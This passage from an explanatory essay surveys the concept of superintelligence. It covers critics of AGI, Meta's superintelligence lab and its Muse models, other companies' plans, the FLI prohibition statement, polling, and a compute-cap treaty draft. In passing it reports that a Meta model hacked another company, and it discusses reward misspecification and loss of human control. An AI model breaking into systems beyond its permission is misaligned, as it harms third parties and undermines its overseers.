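Narayanan and Kapoor barely touch on why companies talk about superintelligence. Other critics focus on this question, though most write about AGI and treat superintelligence as an extension of it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so grand and vague that it can justify almost any expense or harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued for building more data centres despite their effect on the climate because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. It also cites the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

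The institute also argues that AGI is speculative. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was good evidence against the confidence of some companies at the time. But it concerned only one route to AGI, and a researcher could doubt that route while expecting another to work.

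The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the concept is a sales pitch. In *The AI Con* (2025), they answer "definitely not" to the question of whether computers are about to become better than humans at everything. In an excerpt from the book, *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, they describe claims that AI is conscious or sentient as "a tactic to sell you on AI". They ask why so many people warn about the existential risk of superintelligence while spending so much money on it. On a podcast from the broadcaster KQED, they said they regard AI's boosters and its doomers as two sides of the same coin because both tell the public that the technology is enormously powerful.

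Bender and Hanna's charge of incoherence goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They argue that general intelligence cannot be measured at all, and that for more than a century people have used the promise of measuring it to justify racial, gender and class inequality. Their main example is a 2023 Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. The researchers removed the definition when Bender and Hanna told them where it came from.

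The careless citation of this definition is embarrassing, but it does not show that no machine could meet the definition by outperforming people in every field. Companies do profit from saying that superintelligence is near, which is a good reason to discount their word, but the claim could still be true. The charge that it is a sales pitch also fits some companies better than others. Safe Superintelligence has had no product to advertise, although it has had investors to persuade. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, criticizes the book for describing AI as it was in 2020 and says its authors admit to not using the technology.

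Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have a different explanation of why companies want AGI. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI go back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (TESCREAL). Followers of these movements, broadly, hope to transform humanity through technology or give great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, outlines the argument. Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone working on AI shares those values, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* makes clear.

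If Gebru and Torres are right, many of the people pursuing AGI are sincere, which makes it less of a sales pitch. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan, questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative. Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds that don't depend on the history, that AGI can't be properly tested for safety. Engineers test a product against its intended uses, but nobody agrees on what AGI is, and a system meant to do everything has no list of intended uses. This argument would apply even more strongly to superintelligence.

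The most cautious of these critics are Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by sixteen researchers. They mention superintelligence only as a related term that people also dispute. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use one word and assume that they share one goal.
- Vague goals lead to experiments whose claims nobody can refute.
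- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Money and luck decide which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- Many disciplines and communities have no say in the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues advise the field to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. If it does need a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as hard to define as AGI. They do not argue that AGI is impossible or far away, and they do not think a disputed concept is necessarily a bad one, since people also disagree, often usefully, about privacy and fairness.

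The table shows which charges each set of critics makes. "Partly" means that they make a weaker version or mention it only in passing.

| Critics | Idle | Speculative | Incoherent | Unhelpful for policy | Promotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Bender and Hanna | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
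| Gebru and Torres | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Yes, for research goals | Partly |

Hardly any of these critics say outright that the concept makes no practical difference. Most think that the pursuit of AGI or superintelligence has large consequences, most of them bad. In 2026, some of the critics took up the separate question of whether the companies' declared goals answer any of these criticisms.

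### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Four months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their co-authors included three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

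Much of the essay depends on "strong AGI", its term for AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The essay notes that others call this superintelligence. It is a lower bar than Bostrom's, since matching the best humans is enough.

Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. They don't expect this, because they think developers cannot produce strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, and that the need for real-world feedback will limit the pace of progress. They expect humans to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next fifty years. Kokotajlo,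 Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

This agreement weakens the charge of incoherence. Narayanan and Kapoor can still deny that there is a universal scale of intelligence, but they have accepted a description of a machine at least as good as the best humans at virtually everything, and have said what its arrival would mean for their theory. Their remaining disagreement with *AI 2027* is mostly about whether such a machine could be built soon, which falls under the charge that superintelligence is speculative.

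Some of the shared predictions were too cautious. One was that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In mathematics, at least, the OpenAI model's disproof contradicted that prediction in less than a year.

On policy, the two camps agreed that alignment is unsolved and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data could delay one, but they signed the recommendation.

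## From June 2025: Meta, Microsoft and new companies organise around the goal

On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was earning more than $40 billion a quarter from advertising, so it could pay for the attempt without asking investors to wait, as Safe Superintelligence had. Alibaba and Microsoft announced plans for superintelligence that autumn, and in early 2026 one of DeepMind's best-known researchers left to found a company with the same goal.

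### How Meta put the lab together

Meta's AI programme was in trouble at the time. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, critics accused the company of publishing misleading test results for them, and it kept delaying the largest version, Behemoth. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers had "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but Meta did not.

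After failing to buy Safe Superintelligence and the AI search company Perplexity, Zuckerberg paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models. The deal brought Scale's 28-year-old co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta as its first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist and might struggle to win over the many computer scientists at Meta. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research. Meta reportedly put billions of dollars into Friedman's investment firm to recruit him.

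Zuckerberg's memo to staff named eleven researchers who had joined or were about to. Seven of them had helped build OpenAI's models, and most of the others came from Google or Anthropic. The memo describes each person's credentials in a line or so, such as work on training large models, reasoning, or image and speech generation. None of these lines mentions safety or alignment, whereas Safe Superintelligence's founding announcement a year earlier had emphasised safety. Meta may have had safety researchers elsewhere.

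Sam Altman said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* repeated a Wired report that Meta had offered one person at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab more than $1 billion over several years. Meta said some of the details were "off". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the loss of staff to a burglary, and OpenAI began adjusting its own pay.

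Meta spent less on salaries than on infrastructure. It expected capital spending of $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, up from $28 billion in 2023. In January 2026 Zuckerberg started Meta Compute, a programme to add tens of gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. Its leaders include Daniel Gross, who had left Safe Superintelligence for Meta. A month later Meta signed a $100 billion agreement with the chipmaker AMD for up to six gigawatts of hardware. By August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years.

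Sums like these are only weak evidence against the charge that superintelligence is just a sales pitch, because data centres and good researchers are also useful for ordinary chatbots and for choosing which advertisements to show. Meta would have needed most of what it bought simply to catch up with OpenAI.

### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg wrote in the memo that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that Meta's aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". He wanted its models to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He argued that Meta was uniquely placed to deliver superintelligence because it could afford more computing power than smaller developers, already had products with billions of users, and led the market for AI glasses. He added that the company's structure let it act more boldly, presumably referring to his control of most shareholder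 votes.

Mark Zuckerberg made the case for superintelligence publicly in a letter on 30 July 2025. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to help them reach their own goals, have adventures and be a better friend. He expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become people's main computers. He thought the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became a tool for personal empowerment or a force for "replacing large swaths of society".

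Engadget complained that the letter never defines superintelligence or explains how Meta would build it, and noted that it came out hours before Meta was due to report earnings. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found the vision strangely small for the money being spent, because Zuckerberg seemed to be offering Ray-Bans and better Instagram videos while other AI leaders talked about transforming science or society.

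The critics are right that the letter describes a consumer assistant. Such an assistant could still be superintelligent, since "personal" refers to who directs the system, not how capable it is. But an assistant that knew its user well and was no smarter than a competent human secretary could do almost everything the letter describes, and Zuckerberg gave no reason to think more would be needed.

The promise to put superintelligence in people's own hands also conflicts with keeping a model's weights private. In 2024 Zuckerberg had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", as Fortune (2025) recalled. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model and change it. In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg warned that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released this way. The worry is reasonable, because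 a system that far exceeds the best humans would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who wanted to do harm. But if Meta keeps the weights, everyone's personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers, and Meta can alter it, raise its price or switch it off. That is closer to the central control he warned against than he acknowledged.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay ten times as long. This time he presented the concentration of advanced AI in a few companies, institutions or governments as a central danger, and open source as the better path. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. PPC Land pointed out that the essay does not address a world in which everyone has access but some people have much more computing power than others. The essay proposes a "dynamic auction mechanism" for paid computing power,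 which richer users can win by outbidding everyone else.

Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who asked what made Meta think anyone could control something exponentially smarter when today's models were already breaking into other companies' systems. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source, but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

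### Reorganisations and departures

The lab changed shape within two months. On 19 August 2025 Meta split it into four teams, described by Urwin, in *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, built the large language models.
- FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, worked on long-term projects under Rob Fergus.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, put the models into Meta's apps.
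- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, ran the computing infrastructure.

Meta dissolved its AGI foundations team at the same time, and the Wall Street Journal reported a freeze on AI hiring the next day. In October the company cut about 600 jobs from the lab, all of them outside TBD Lab. Wang said the cuts would undo earlier bureaucratic sprawl. That month Meta also hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab.

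Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's best-known scientist, left the company in November 2025. He had helped to launch FAIR after joining Meta in 2013 and had been chief AI scientist since 2018. He left because he thought large language models, on which Meta was spending most of its money, were a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. He founded AMI Labs, which works on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves instead of predicting text.

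Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, moved to Meta in August 2026 after returning to OpenAI earlier that year, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch left in September after less than a year, having delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant.

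In August, Meta reportedly also dropped a plan to reorganise the company around AI, which would have meant laying off thousands of people. The AI wasn't good enough, according to *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026). This is a single press report about one company's plans, but it fits the normal-technology view well, because Meta had a strong incentive to replace staff with its own models, needed nobody's permission, and still held back.

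### The Muse models and how they ranked

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta subtitled *Introducing Muse Spark* "Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence" and used similar wording for later releases. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis scored most of these models on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. The table's scores come directly from Artificial Analysis, except for the September score, which was relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the December score, which comes from Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index in October, so earlier and later scores are not comparable.

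| Released in 2026 | Model | Index version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 4 | 43 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 4 | 51 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 4 | 54 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 4 | 62 |
| October | Muse Wonder | 5 | 44 |
| November | Muse Ember | 5 | 36 |
| December | Muse Ember 1.1 | 5 | 41 |

Meta caught up quickly over the summer. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put Meta's model nine points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put the gap to the top at seven points and Meta level with SpaceXAI for third place among American developers. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third of all models, behind two of Anthropic's, though only Meta's partners could use that version. Zuckerberg's memo had called for reaching the frontier "in the next year or so",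 and fourteen months later Meta had more or less done so.

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October and called it and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, "a major leap toward personal superintelligence" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). In an interview for Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Wang described them as "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world". Meta would not say whether it would release the models' weights.

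The independent results were less favourable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its new index two weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46, and Muse Wonder scored 44. Meta had a good model in October, but calling it competitive with the best was generous. Muse Wonder Full did come first in one of the nine tests, an office-work benchmark called GDP.pdf, where it got a third of the tasks entirely right.

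Meta also published an analysis comparing each model's score on the kinds of task it had trained for with its score on unfamiliar kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger base model (the network before developers train it for particular tasks), which it says makes later training carry over more widely. If this is right, bigger models become more general as well as more skilled. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and the comparison covers only two models.

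From November the lab turned to cheaper models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Muse Ember scored eight points lower than Muse Wonder but cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Muse Ember also declined to answer 64% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, so it got few right but seldom made things up. A company that wants to offer an assistant to billions of people needs cheap, fairly reliable models.

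Meta's results for the December update include a test called the Personal Superintelligence Index, which Meta lists among its tests for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Muse Ember 1.1 scored 50.6 out of 100, against 37.8 for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and 36.1 for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. All three are budget models, and nobody suggests that any of them is partly superintelligent in the usual sense. Eighteen months earlier, Meta had used the word "superintelligence" to describe "a new era for humanity".

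### Alibaba and Microsoft

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented a roadmap to ASI at the company's cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. Wu regarded AGI as a certainty and only the starting point. In the first of the roadmap's three stages, AI learns from the written record of human knowledge and acquires general reasoning ability. In the second, which Wu thought had already begun, it uses tools and acts in the real world to assist people. In the third, it learns directly from raw data about the physical world, improves itself and surpasses humans.

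The last stage of Alibaba's plan is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Wu gave much less detail about how to reach it than about the infrastructure. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it would earn money from the first two stages even if nobody reached the third.

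Microsoft followed on 6 November, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AGI by itself until the two companies lifted that restriction in October.

Suleyman called the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems that stay within set limits and mostly focus on particular problems, and he rejected the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Medicine was his leading example. Microsoft had reported that summer that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20%.

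A system that diagnoses diseases far better than any doctor, but does little else, is more like AlphaFold or a chess program than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suleyman chose these limits because a specialised system should be easier to contain. But Microsoft competes with companies that want to build general systems, and customers may prefer one system that does everything. Suleyman acknowledged that nobody had yet solved the problem of containing and aligning advanced AI, and that developers would have to work on it together.

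The word spread beyond companies too. In August 2026 it turned up in the name of a nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver led the research at DeepMind behind AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated mission is to create superintelligence. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first major investment). Safe Superintelligence had the same valuation after its first round.

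Silver plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Most developers use this technique to improve models already trained on large amounts of human writing, but Silver wants a system that learns mainly from its own experience. The attraction is that a machine that imitates people may never far surpass them, whereas AlphaZero trained without any human games and still became much stronger than any human player.

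It is unclear whether this approach works outside games. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a small program can apply the rules of chess and determine who won. Discovering a drug or running a business can't be simulated perfectly, the results may take years, and somebody has to decide what counts as success. A badly chosen reward is also a safety problem, because the system will optimise for what its makers measured even where that differs from what they wanted. Mathematics and programming are promising places to start, since a computer can check many of the answers.

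Ineffable has been hiring people who have worked on AI for games other than board games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reported that three of the six had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that could beat the best players at StarCraft II, a video game in which players act in real time and cannot see everything their opponents do. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on the same Nvidia Vera Rubin hardware that Safe Superintelligence would soon get. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described Ineffable as having "grand ambitions and no product".

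### Developers that prefer other words

Two of the strongest developers did not join the companies organising around superintelligence. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about "powerful AI" because he found "AGI" imprecise and thought it had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work faster than a person. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

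Anthropic's goal is more ambitious than most of what Meta and Microsoft have described as superintelligence. A list based only on use of the word would omit Anthropic but include Meta's glasses. Amodei continued to use the term "powerful AI" in a long essay on the technology's risks in January 2026.

Google DeepMind has mostly kept using the term "AGI". Its 2023 grid treats superintelligence as the highest level of AGI, so the company can aim for superintelligence and still call its goal AGI. LeCun preferred a third term, "advanced machine intelligence". FAIR used that term for its long-term aim while it was part of a division named after superintelligence. LeCun's new company takes its initials from the same term.

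It is less certain whether these preferences lasted through 2026. Urwin's article, updated in April, still described Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI as working towards AGI. But it also listed OpenAI among the developers that had not yet explicitly turned to superintelligence, ten months after Altman had called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. In September, Kahn described the new companies' mission as superintelligence, but used the looser phrase "advanced artificial intelligence" for the goal of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That suggests the older companies' public language still seemed mixed, at least to a reporter who follows them closely.

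## October 2025: A public call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Earlier that year, most of the concept's academic critics had doubted that anyone could build it soon. The signatories took the AI companies' stated goal seriously and wanted the companies to be stopped from pursuing it.

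### The sentence and its preamble

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until two conditions were met: scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and there was "strong public buy-in".

The preamble justifies the call by noting that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building, within the coming decade, a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording is close to Bostrom's definition. It then lists concerns ranging from people losing their economic role to human extinction. The same text would have made little sense in 2022, when no large company said it was building superintelligence.

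The sentence does not specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would measure a consensus, or how much risk scientists could accept. On the last point, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that he wanted the risk of everyone dying, or of people losing control of the future, to be very low: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now".

FLI's website gives other dates for the Statement, with 22 September 2025 in its list of open letters and 27 March 2026 now on the launch press release. But the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives 22 October, and plex (2025) shared the link on a discussion forum that evening in *Statement on Superintelligence*.

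### Who signed and who did not

The first news reports, such as The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, gave a figure of more than 2,000 signatories. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had over 15,000 by the end of the day and nearly 65,000 by about the end of the month. The Statement's own page has since shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of open letters shows 134,015. The larger figure may be newer, since the list also includes a letter from March 2026. Depending on which figure is right, the total has either roughly doubled since the first ten days or grown only slightly.

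The signatories, who agree on little else, include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the singer Kate Bush, two prominent American evangelicals and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

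The signatories also don't all mean the same thing by superintelligence. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects some of their reasons. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals, objected to autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought big technology companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people, gets children hooked and earns a fortune from advertising. His view is closer to Bender and Hanna's charge of a sales pitch than to Hinton's fear of losing control. The press release also sets a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

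AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* noted that the senior leaders of the major AI developers had not signed. Some of their employees did sign, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Two earlier letters

Some of those leaders had signed a warning two and a half years earlier. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

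| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI |
| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| How long | At least six months | No time given | Until both conditions hold |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | All three signed | Did not sign |

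The pattern in the last row arises because a company can call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and keep training models, but it can't endorse either of the other two statements and do the same. The pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, and no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, founded a new AI company within months.

The October 2025 demand is milder than the pause letter in one way. In 2023, FLI asked developers to stop immediately at the level they had already reached. Under the Statement, they could keep improving their models as long as the result was not superintelligence. But nobody knows how far away superintelligence is. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of designing better ones, a developer could move from a permitted model to a forbidden one quickly, and perhaps without noticing. A prohibition would therefore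 have to cover some models that fall short of superintelligence.

### What Americans told pollsters

FLI published a poll three days before the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reproduces the description that respondents read first. The description defined "superhuman AI" in almost the same terms as the Statement's preamble and gave examples such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

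Of the respondents, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, including 30% who said nobody should ever develop it. Only about a third of all respondents therefore took the Statement's position that development should wait for proof of safety. Another 16% were content to leave development to normal business processes or wanted it as fast as possible, and 16% fell somewhere in between. Opposition was 72% among people who scored high on the pollster's test of knowledge about current AI and 49% among those who scored low, so the result does not depend on ignorance of the technology.

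The wording was fairly balanced about benefits and risks, but respondents also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", which probably alarmed some of them. People also tended to agree with whatever regulation the pollster described. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Regulating AI like software was at least as popular as the pause, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both.

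FLI's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. It includes people who were unsure or were happy with the way things were already going, so 64% is the fairer number.

Independent pollsters found similar unease in 2026, though their main questions were about AI in general. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026) and that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human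 control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

People who are concerned about AI do not necessarily support a ban. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute, which works on AI regulation and is not a neutral party, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In that survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which is very nearly the Statement's first condition. But when the choice was between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, respondents preferred standards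 by 66% to 21%. They preferred a temporary ban to no regulation at all by 63% to 17%.

The ban in that survey is much wider than the Statement's because it would freeze AI at its current level. A question about superintelligence alone might get different results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Most Americans seem to want proof that it can be controlled before anyone builds it, but it is less clear that they want a prohibition if strict rules would protect them equally well. All these polls surveyed Americans, and the Statement doesn't specify whose buy-in counts.

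### What a prohibition would have to measure

A developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, so a law against superintelligence needs a warning sign that inspectors can check before training. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. An inspector can estimate this from hardware and electricity records without understanding the model.

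In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement setting out how such a prohibition would work. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 20 times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing AI.

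To verify compliance, members would track AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips to declared sites that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in a long training run. At that lower rate, sixteen of them would reach the monitored level in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the forbidden one. A single exempt cluster therefore poses little threat to the agreement, although a secret network of hundreds of them would be a threat.

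The same amount of compute produces more capable AI every year as researchers find better methods. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds a year, a training run at the limit would after two years achieve what had once taken nine times as much compute. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make training more efficient or bring superintelligence closer. Research is harder to police than chips because ideas can come from anyone, while chips come from a few factories. The draft relies on national laws, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers to enforce the research ban. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy the hardware of a country that was trying to build superintelligence.

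Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it straight away. They acknowledged that new methods could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

People who want to stop superintelligence also disagree on how high to set the cap on computation. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had suggested 10²⁷ operations earlier in 2025, a thousand times the draft's limit. A higher cap does less damage to useful AI, but it works only if superintelligence can't be built within it, and there is no way to check that in advance.

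### Objections and replies

When the Statement came out, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that it was too vague to turn into policy. FLI had partly answered this in the preamble, which says the aim is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Stuart Russell described the demand as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description is hard to reconcile with FLI's own publicity. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts want to ban superintelligence, and FLI used "ban" in its newsletter headline.

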